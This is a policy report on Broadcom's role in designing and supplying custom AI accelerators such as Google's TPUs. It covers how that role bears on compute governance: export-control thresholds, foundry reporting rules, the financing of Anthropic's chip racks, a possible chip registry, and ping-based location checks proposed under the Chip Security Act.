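# What Broadcom's role as a chip designer means for compute governance

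## What Broadcom does in the making of AI chips, and how much depends on it

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Broadcom is an American semiconductor company that turns Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's designs for AI chips into designs a factory can make. It also sells many of the switch chips that carry data between the machines of a cluster. Most thinking about compute governance has focused on Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, which leaves out a growing range of chips that Nvidia neither designs nor sells.

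Hardware appeals to regulators because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model in hours, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of algorithms with them. An accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and install. Inspectors can count accelerators, and governments can ban their sale. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so the largest projects are hard to hide. Very few firms can make the chips, which makes their production a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls what passes through.

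Nvidia was the natural starting point for governing AI chips because it designed most of the accelerators in use, sold them widely and published their specifications. A rule could name a level of performance, and everyone knew which products it covered. When the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, it was targeting Nvidia's A100 and H100. The H100 is also the usual unit for counting AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, counts them in multiples of one H100. This approach works badly for custom accelerators, which are made to one customer's design. They often have no open market, and several companies hold the information about what they are, how many exist and where they are. One of those companies is Broadcom, which calls these chips XPUs.

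### From architecture to data centre

Google decides the architecture of Ironwood, the seventh generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), including which arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how many chips work together as one machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), each Ironwood chip has two large cores for matrix arithmetic, four smaller specialised cores and 192 gigabytes of memory, and 9,216 chips work together in a pod.

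Once a chip's architecture is settled, somebody has to work out where billions of transistors go and how to wire them so that signals arrive on time and the chip doesn't overheat. This is physical design, the core of what a design partner such as Broadcom does. Broadcom also supplies circuit blocks that it has already developed. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, listed them on the September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. They include SerDes circuits, which combine many parallel streams of data into a few very fast ones, and links between the pieces of silicon inside one package. Others connect the processor to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit right next to it. Broadcom also provides packaging technology. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's newest platform fits more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to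 12 memory stacks into one package, whereas the conventional method is limited to about 2,500 square millimetres.

Tan also said that Broadcom gets TPUs from definition to production without redoing the design. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a faulty first version can delay a chip project by many months, so customers probably care about this most.

Broadcom sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the wafers and does the advanced packaging. Broadcom also arranges the supply of wafers, memory and substrates (the boards on which the silicon sits), and sells the customer a finished part. Amie Thuener, its finance chief, told analysts that the growing amount of memory in each XPU is lowering the company's gross margin, which would not happen if Broadcom sold only design work. Broadcom plans to open its own substrate plant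 in Singapore in fiscal 2027.

### Who sells Anthropic its TPUs

Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the buyer, owner and operator of a chip are usually the same company. Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, is a harder case, and it matters because Tan expects it to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027. If Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Google holds the record of who is using the chips. Broadcom has its own sales record if it supplies the racks.

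In April 2026, the companies did not make Broadcom's role clear. Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with both Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. (Companies measure AI capacity by the electric power it draws; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) According to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, Anthropic "will access through Broadcom approximately 3.5 gigawatts" of that capacity if Anthropic's commercial success continues. This wording could mean that Broadcom would be the seller, the landlord or a guarantor.

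In June, Broadcom (2026) launched a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, starting with $35 billion for a little over a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a company created solely for this purpose borrows from investors, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks go into sites that Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, supplies to Anthropic. At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings.

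So Anthropic neither buys these TPUs nor rents them from Google. The seller is very likely Broadcom, which reports delivering Ironwood in high volume to both Anthropic and Google. However, Epoch AI at one point describes the systems as coming from Google, which designed them.

Anthropic also uses the other route, renting capacity from Google. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google holds the customer record for any TPUs rented with that money. The two routes are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware places the gigawatt that comes online in 2026 under Anthropic's cloud agreement with Google, while Broadcom counts a 2026 gigawatt among its own deliveries. A traceable loan and named sites support Broadcom's account, and there may well be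 two separate gigawatts. But a regulator who relied on adding up company statements could count one gigawatt twice, or miss one.

Broadcom also backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion of debt for these racks, which chip sellers don't usually do. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers the protected lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. Quartz (2026) notes that this backing gave the deal borrowing costs in line with Broadcom's own creditworthiness. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

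That probably helps record-keeping. Lenders who pay on delivery and hold the racks as collateral want evidence that the racks exist and are where they should be, as does a guarantor with $29 billion at stake. They have this commercial motive even without a law, though their contracts may require much less than a regulator would.

Thuener said in September that outside investors, not Broadcom, would fund such deals, but by October this looked less clear-cut. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash for now. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If Broadcom supplies them, it will hold more of the sales record and Google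 will hold less.

### Customers, commitments and revenue

Broadcom has six XPU customers, and Tan expects four of them to be huge. These are the plans he gave in September, from Statementdog's transcript:

| Customer | Accelerator | What Broadcom expects to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars' worth a year for the next several years |
| Anthropic | TPU (Google's design) | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 more in 2027, 10 more in 2028 |
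| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successors | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, over 5 in 2028 |
| Meta | MTIA | Three generations by the end of 2027, 3 gigawatts in all through 2028 |

These forecasts come from the seller, and they change quickly. In April the figure for Anthropic was 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 on, and five months later it was 5 gigawatts for 2027 alone. Tan conceded that the 30 gigawatts or so that his customers want over 2027 and 2028 may not all be running by then, since chips can't be used until there is a powered building to put them in. In Broadcom's filing on the Google contract, "through up to 2031" most naturally applies to the supply of networking and other rack components, and the agreement to develop and supply TPUs is described only as "long term".

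Tom's Hardware identifies the remaining two customers as Fujitsu of Japan and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Because ByteDance is a customer, Broadcom's records matter for export control as well as for the oversight of American labs.

Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its third fiscal quarter, which ended on 2 August 2026. This was 221% more than a year earlier, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter. XPUs brought in 73% of the $16.7 billion and networking the rest. Broadcom will publish its next results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, more than six times Broadcom's AI chip revenue.

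Revenue overstates Nvidia's lead, though, because custom chips are cheaper. On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, against about $40 billion for a competitor, presumably Nvidia. On those very rough figures, Nvidia's lead in gigawatts would be closer to two to one.

### A fifth of the world's AI compute

Computing power is a better measure than dollars or gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Google held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of them. This implies a world total of about 20 million, with TPUs making up nearly 20%. Epoch AI's range for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million, which would put their share between 16% and 22% if the count of other chips is right, but that count is also uncertain.

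Nearly all of this computing power appears to come from chips Broadcom worked on, because it has helped with seven generations of TPU since 2014. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, had some part in the Ironwood TPU, which would slightly lower Broadcom's total. Meta's MTIA chips would raise it, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its data because Meta makes far fewer chips than Google does. The conversion into H100s uses each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a fair guide to how much work the chip does in practice.

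The bigger problem is that the data are a year old. Broadcom's share has probably grown since then, because its XPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 3.5 times those of a year earlier, while Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled.

A regulator could also learn where most of the chips are without going through Broadcom, by asking the companies that own them. The same Epoch AI data show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Asking only those five would miss the racks at the Fluidstack sites, however, which none of them owns.

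### Could the customers leave?

Broadcom handles a fifth of the world's AI compute, but it is a chokepoint only if its customers have no alternative. How long they would need to change design partners is uncertain. The closest evidence is Tan's remark that OpenAI has been working on its chips for two or three years and Meta for three. OpenAI received its first chip only in the summer of 2026. A customer that already has an architecture and a team should need less time, though a new partner would lose some of the time saved in learning the design. One to two years seems reasonable, but it is only a guess. Customers can also shorten the wait by hiring a second partner before they need one.

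Google has done this with the eighth generation of its TPU, in which Broadcom has the version called 8i and MediaTek has 8t. Tan pointed out that 8i is shipping first even though MediaTek's project began earlier, which suggests the work is hard. For a regulator, the existence of 8t matters more than its lateness. Broadcom describes 8i as a chip for inference, the running of finished models. If the "t" stands for training, then MediaTek, not Broadcom, has the version most relevant to rules about training runs.

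Amazon designs its AI chips without Broadcom. Its Trainium accelerators come from Annapurna Labs, a design house it bought in 2015, with some help from Marvell, Broadcom's main American rival. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium chips by December 2025. About half a million were running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana in October 2025, and OpenAI has a deal for 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI, which Tan expects to be Broadcom's largest customers in 2028, therefore both have another source of custom chips.

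Leaving Broadcom can be difficult. Microsoft, which also works with Marvell, had its Maia 200 chip delayed by about six months after OpenAI asked for design changes and members of the chip team left. Tesla gave up on its Dojo chip. There are also few alternatives, as Tom's Hardware estimates that Broadcom and Marvell together account for roughly 95% of custom-chip co-design.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it is working with Samsung on next-generation chips, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, points out that nobody outside the two firms knows whether Samsung will supply memory, manufacture the chips or help to design them. Samsung would displace Broadcom, which is already developing OpenAI's third-generation chip, only if it did design work. If it manufactured the chips, it would take work from TSMC instead.

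### Broadcom and TSMC

For now, TSMC is a much narrower chokepoint than Broadcom. It makes chips for all five big American cloud companies and for Broadcom, and it packages Nvidia's chips too. Its packaging capacity is scarcer than its wafers. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of that capacity for 2026 at about 60%, Broadcom's at 15% and AMD's at 11%. A rule that bound TSMC would therefore reach all three companies, while a rule that bound Broadcom would reach a quarter as much packaging capacity as one that bound Nvidia. Some chips are made elsewhere, such as Huawei's, which come from the Chinese foundry SMIC, and Tesla has a contract with Samsung. Broadcom warns investors that it depends on contract manufacturers and a small number of suppliers.

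But a foundry sees little of what happens to chips after they leave. TSMC knows a chip's layout and the number of wafers, but has less reason to know who ends up with the chips or where they are used. US export rules already use designers to fill part of this gap, by letting a foundry rely on an approved designer's statement of a chip's performance. Broadcom knows the customer, the quantity and, for the Anthropic racks, very likely the destination. It is also incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in Palo Alto, so American regulators can deal with it directly.

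The case for treating Broadcom as a control point rests mostly on how much its customers depend on it. The Next Web (2026) calls the company an "increasingly indispensable node" between Google's chips and Anthropic's models. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, believes that its six customers account for the vast majority of demand for AI compute. They also buy plenty of Nvidia chips, but none of them could replace Broadcom quickly. Even if they can do without Broadcom by 2029, it may still be worth regulating in 2027.

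The opposing case is that Broadcom is a contractor whose customers have alternatives. Google owns the TPU's architecture and can give the next version to MediaTek, which is outside the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI can use more of Amazon's Trainium chips. Meta has ordered millions of chips from Nvidia and says its own chips don't replace them. A regulatory burden on Broadcom alone would give all of these companies another reason to go elsewhere. On this view, a regulator would do better to use TSMC for leverage and ask the chips' owners for information.

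The stronger case depends on what the regulator wants. Barring Broadcom from supplying a customer would hurt that customer for perhaps one generation of chips, after which it would have another partner. A duty to keep records would stay effective for longer, because a customer that moved to Marvell would take its paperwork there, and the regulator could impose the same duty on Marvell.

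## Deciding which custom chips the rules cover, and counting them

A record-keeping rule has to define which chips it covers. US export law already has a definition that includes custom accelerators. Category 3A090 of the export-control list names tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits (chips built for one job) alongside graphics processors like Nvidia's. Chips fall into the category mostly because of their speed, so the lack of an open market for Google's chips makes no difference.

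### Measuring a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips usually run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is about the same for either format. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest part of the category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips, each with a TPP below 4,800.

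Google lists Ironwood's peak as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 4,614 × 8, or about 36,900, nearly eight times the threshold. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

The density test covers some chips that score below 4,800 TPP, such as the MTIA chip Meta described in 2024. Meta says the chip peaks at 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second and measures 421 square millimetres. That gives it a TPP of 2,832 and a density of 6.7, which puts it under 3A090.a. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a peak speed for its Jalapeño chip, but to score below 4,800, Jalapeño would have to be less than a third as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022.

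The calculation is easy for anyone who has the specifications, but a company that makes chips for its own use doesn't need to publish them. Broadcom does the physical design, so it should know the number of arithmetic units, the clock speed and the silicon area. It could give a regulator a reliable TPP figure for every accelerator it works on, including those whose owners publish no specifications.

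Classification alone produces few records, however. A chip in 3A090.a needs a licence for export to certain countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chip is going. Ironwood chips shipped from TSMC in Taiwan to a Google data centre in Iowa need no licence, and most of the accelerators Broadcom sells probably don't need one either.

### Whose word counts

Foundries are badly placed to check a chip's speed before it ships, even though they are the obvious place to do it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gave the reasons in its January rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway. Customers can also lie.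 Alper, reporting for Reuters, traces the rule to chips that TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo and that later turned up inside Huawei's AI processors. The House Select Committee on China (2025) puts the number of chips made for a Huawei shell company at nearly three million.

The rule therefore requires the foundry to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to overturn the presumption is for the foundry or a government-approved packaging company to confirm that the chip has a low transistor count. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

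The other way is a statement from a designer the government trusts. "Approved" designers are on a published list. "Authorized" designers are not on it, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to the US government.

The original approved list of 33 companies included Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon. It also included Marvell and MediaTek, so a customer that left Broadcom for either of them would still have an approved design partner. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

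Approval does not exempt a chip that is above the threshold. An honest statement about Ironwood would only confirm that it is controlled. Approval probably helps Broadcom most with its switch chips, the largest of which are likely to have far more than 30 billion transistors but do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. Without a statement from Broadcom, TSMC would have to treat them as AI accelerators. Approval has a smaller benefit for the accelerators. A licence exception lets companies move controlled chips between countries for manufacturing and storage, and the 2025 rule limited it to chips from approved or authorized designers.

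The rule works least well when two companies share the design. Google and Broadcom are both approved, so it hardly matters which of them counts as the TPU's designer. For Jalapeño, OpenAI needs no status of its own if Broadcom counts as the designer, but if OpenAI does, it has to qualify as an authorized designer or apply for approval.

OpenAI would still have a few weeks to do that. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from 13 April 2026 to 31 December. Until then, a company that meets the conditions counts as authorized without applying. After that, it keeps the status only if it has applied, and the status expires 180 days after the application. A company that applied on the last day and heard nothing would lose its status in late June 2027.

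### The November 2026 rule

For over a year it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the foundry rule. It referred to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, sent a letter asking for confirmation that the foundry rule was still in effect. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that the administration had dropped the foundry rule, but Moolenaar wrote only that it had dropped the Diffusion Rule.

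BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, largely settled whether the foundry presumption still applies. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and amends the presumption, and BIS would have no reason to amend a presumption that no longer applied.

The amendment removes the transistor-count route for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or the restricted country groups, which include China and Russia. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the aim is to stop Chinese owners from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. These designers can now overturn the presumption only by being approved or authorized. A company headquartered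 in China can't be approved or authorized, so the foundry has to treat every advanced logic chip such a company designs as controlled.

Exports of controlled chips to the same five countries now need a licence too. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. If Google put TPUs in a data centre in Singapore, no licence would be needed, but the government would get a report, which it doesn't get for a data centre in Iowa.

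The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely rather than import. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the US government had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, with linked data centres counted together.

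The 12 million limit is low. About 760 H100s reach it, or 325 Ironwood chips, which is less than 4% of a single pod. To apply the limit to custom chips, an exporter has to know their TPP and who will rent them. Broadcom can supply the TPP, but Google or whoever runs the data centre has the records of who rents the chips.

### Broadcom and ByteDance

Broadcom's work for ByteDance is a test case for several of these rules. In June 2024 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the two companies were working on a 5-nanometre AI chip that TSMC would make and that would comply with US export limits. ByteDance apparently remains a customer, but the chip's current design is not public, so this discussion covers how the rules would treat a chip like the one Reuters described.

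To comply, the chip would have to be slow for its size. A copy of Meta's 2024 MTIA would exceed the performance density limit, and a lower tier of the category, 3A090.b, covers many chips just under the main limits. Broadcom could calculate the figures before handing over the design.

TSMC would then need a reason to set aside the presumption, and when two companies share the design, that depends on which one counts as the designer. Broadcom's statement is enough if Broadcom is the designer, but if ByteDance is, no statement is enough and TSMC has to treat the chip as controlled however slow it is. Broadcom might count because the government has vetted it and it knows how fast the chip is. But the stated purpose of the November amendment is to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use chip factories elsewhere, and ByteDance is such a company. The argument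 for requiring a licence looks stronger than the argument for skipping one, though a company with a contract to fulfil might well read the rule the other way. BIS could remove the doubt by saying which firm is the designer when one supplies the architecture and another the layout.

If the chips were above the threshold, sending them to a ByteDance subsidiary abroad would not avoid the licence requirement. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that BIS has said sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia need a licence. In June, two senators also asked for tighter rules to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries.

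ByteDance could also rent computing power. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media, and recommending videos is TikTok's main business. The same accelerators can often run a language model, and Broadcom would have no way of knowing whether they were being used for that or for recommendations.

### What foundries report

The 2025 rule creates a count of sorts by requiring foundries to report to the US government every quarter on the controlled chips they have made for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantity sold. It also includes a form on which the foundry notes warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination.

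But this duty covers only authorized designers. BIS says it wanted information about companies that were not on the initial approved list, and a foundry can stop reporting on a designer once that designer is approved. Broadcom is an approved designer, so TSMC does not have to report its orders under this provision, and those orders include nearly all TPUs. One passage in the rule's introduction mentions foundries reporting the results of their checks on both approved and authorized designers, but the section that sets out the quarterly reports names only authorized ones.

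The government therefore gets the number of Jalapeño chips every quarter if OpenAI counts as the designer and is merely authorized, but gets nothing if Broadcom counts as the designer. A chip for ByteDance could also go unreported if TSMC accepted Broadcom as the chip's designer.

The exemption is sensible because the rule was meant to catch smugglers, and Broadcom is unlikely to be one. But it leaves out the largest producers, including Nvidia, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much computing power exists and who has it. BIS reserved the power to require approved designers to report, but only if they raise national security or foreign policy concerns.

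### Estimating the count from Broadcom's accounts

Without reports, outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's disclosures to investors. The company had $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024 and said XPUs made up roughly 65% to 70% of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI puts Google's 2025 spending at around $12 billion.

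The next step is to divide by the price of a chip, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI estimates that the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly for an Ironwood chip cost $4,600 to $5,500 in total. It assumes that Broadcom's gross margin is about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. Allowing for uncertainty in both the cost and the margin, Epoch AI estimates a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money than Epoch AI's median.

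The mix of chips matters even more for the count. The cheaper v6e, from the previous generation, has a median price of $4,100, so $12 billion would buy 1 million Ironwoods or 2.9 million v6es. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate how many of each Google bought. Total computing power depends much less on the mix. Google rates the v6e at about 1,840 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 2.9 million of them would provide only about 17% more computing power than 1 million Ironwoods.

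Epoch AI's final range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents extends about 20% either side of the middle, which may be too narrow. When Epoch AI applied a similar revenue method to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the result was 15% below the company's own figure, and Nvidia discloses much more than Broadcom does. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, based on evidence from data centres, was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then announced 1.4 million.

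The method is also getting harder to use. Broadcom's XPU revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $12.2 billion, as much as Epoch AI estimates Google spent in all of 2025. Some of that revenue came from Meta's and OpenAI's chips, and Broadcom doesn't publish the split. If it had all come from Ironwood, Epoch AI's prices would imply between 830,000 and 1.24 million chips in three months. Broadcom also sells whole racks, which may make the price per chip harder to work out.

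An estimate like this is accurate enough to work out Google's share of the world's computing power. But it can't help enforce the November rule, because a 20% error on 4 million H100 equivalents is about a thousand times the amount that triggers the licence requirement.

### What a registry would need

A chip registry would replace the estimate with a record of each accelerator, from the factory to the data centre and eventually to the scrapyard. For TPUs, no single company could fill it in:

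| Company | What it could report | What it would often not know |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chips made and packaged, by product | Peak speed, final owner, location |
| Broadcom | Peak speed, serial numbers, chips shipped, buyer and delivery address | Later moves and resales, who is using the chips |
| Google | Chips received, installed, rented out and retired | TPUs that Broadcom sells to others |

For the Anthropic racks, the financing company that owns them and the operator of the site would have to report too.

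The companies would need to agree on what to count. Nvidia's chief executive once said that 6 million Blackwell processors had shipped, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting pieces of silicon, and each finished processor contains two. If TSMC counted pieces of silicon for a similar design and Broadcom counted finished processors, half the chips would appear to be missing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that TSMC packages 1 million TPUs in a year. Broadcom rejects 30,000, keeps 70,000 in stock and ships 900,000. Google reports receiving 700,000, and the company that leases racks to Anthropic reports 150,000. That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, which could be in transit or could have been sold without being registered. Suppose Google also lists Anthropic's 150,000, because they are TPUs and Anthropic is a Google customer. The owners' total is then 1 million, the same number TSMC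 packaged. A regulator who compared only those two totals would miss both the 150,000 chips counted twice and the 50,000 missing. Comparing the owners' total with Broadcom's 900,000 shipments would reveal the mistake, and Broadcom's serial numbers would show which chips were involved.

In the Sophgo case, by contrast, TSMC's own records would have balanced, because it knew that it had made the chips and whom it had sold them to. But a registry could have shown that no data centre ever reported receiving a very large number of them. Huawei would have been unlikely to report them itself, so the regulator would have had to treat the missing entries as a warning. Missing entries are easier to investigate with Broadcom's accelerators, because there are only six customers and most of them are large companies that regulators can question.

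Broadcom could reasonably object that reporting quarterly shipments by customer would let a competitor see how fast Google or OpenAI was growing. The registry would therefore have to be confidential and well protected. The extra work would probably be small, since Broadcom already needs most of this information to send invoices. A regulator could start by extending the foundries' existing quarterly reports to cover chips made for approved designers, which would show how many were made. It would have to require Broadcom separately to report where they went.

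## Fitting custom accelerators with location checks and other mechanisms

A registry would show where Broadcom delivered a chip, but not whether the chip is still there a year later. Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to make exporters use some method of telling whether an AI chip has ended up in China or another arms-embargoed country.

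The Act will probably become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to that bill, along with two other export-control measures. His was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The final text was due within days.

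### What the Act would require

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a full text of the Act as an amendment to the House's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), though the final version may differ. The text covers data-centre chips in category 3A090 and the computers that contain them, so it would cover Ironwood. It leaves out switch chips, so much of Broadcom's networking business would be unaffected.

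It also leaves out every chip in the United States. Neither a TPU in Iowa nor Anthropic's racks at Lake Mariner in New York State would need a location check, but a TPU in a Google data centre in Singapore would need one.

Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue a final rule, and it could accept any of these methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be
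- periodic certification that no chips are missing, as long as a US company or its subsidiary has continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal
- ping-based checks, which measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that the chip hasn't gone to a banned destination

The requirements could differ by region and company. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

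The text leaves Commerce to work out who has to do the checking. Companies that only manufacture chips are exempt, so TSMC would have no duty, but for a TPU the duty could fall on Google or Broadcom. Even if it fell on Google, Broadcom might have to help. Commerce could keep what would amount to a registry of covered chips abroad, recording each chip's location and user, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chips.

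### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key. This shows that the right chip answered, and the random number shows that nobody recorded the answer earlier.
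4. The landmark halves the time the exchange took and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be further away than the result.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

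Suppose a chip should be in Singapore but is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its reply to a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, while a chip in Singapore could reply in a few. A slow reply could also be caused by a busy network rather than smuggling, so the regulator would ping the chip again, and perhaps send an inspector if the replies stayed slow.

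This method is less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, although a chip near the Chinese border would need a landmark close by. But GPS signals are easier to fake and, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, often can't get through a data centre's walls.

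The check fails if a smuggler can copy the secret key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer every ping while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Singapore, the chip will pass, so regulators would still need the November rule on remote access.

The landmark servers are cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At Epoch AI's median price for Ironwood, the higher figure would buy about 1,000 chips. An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost below $1 million for several years, but it assumed only a few dozen landmarks. The cost of the servers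 doesn't include investigating chips that fail the check.

### The dispute over tracking

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most thorough recent assessment. Its researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

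CSET warns that location pings have "significant shortcomings" and expects them mostly to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Those leads would still be useful. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers and a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales.

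The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" is hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's chips. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

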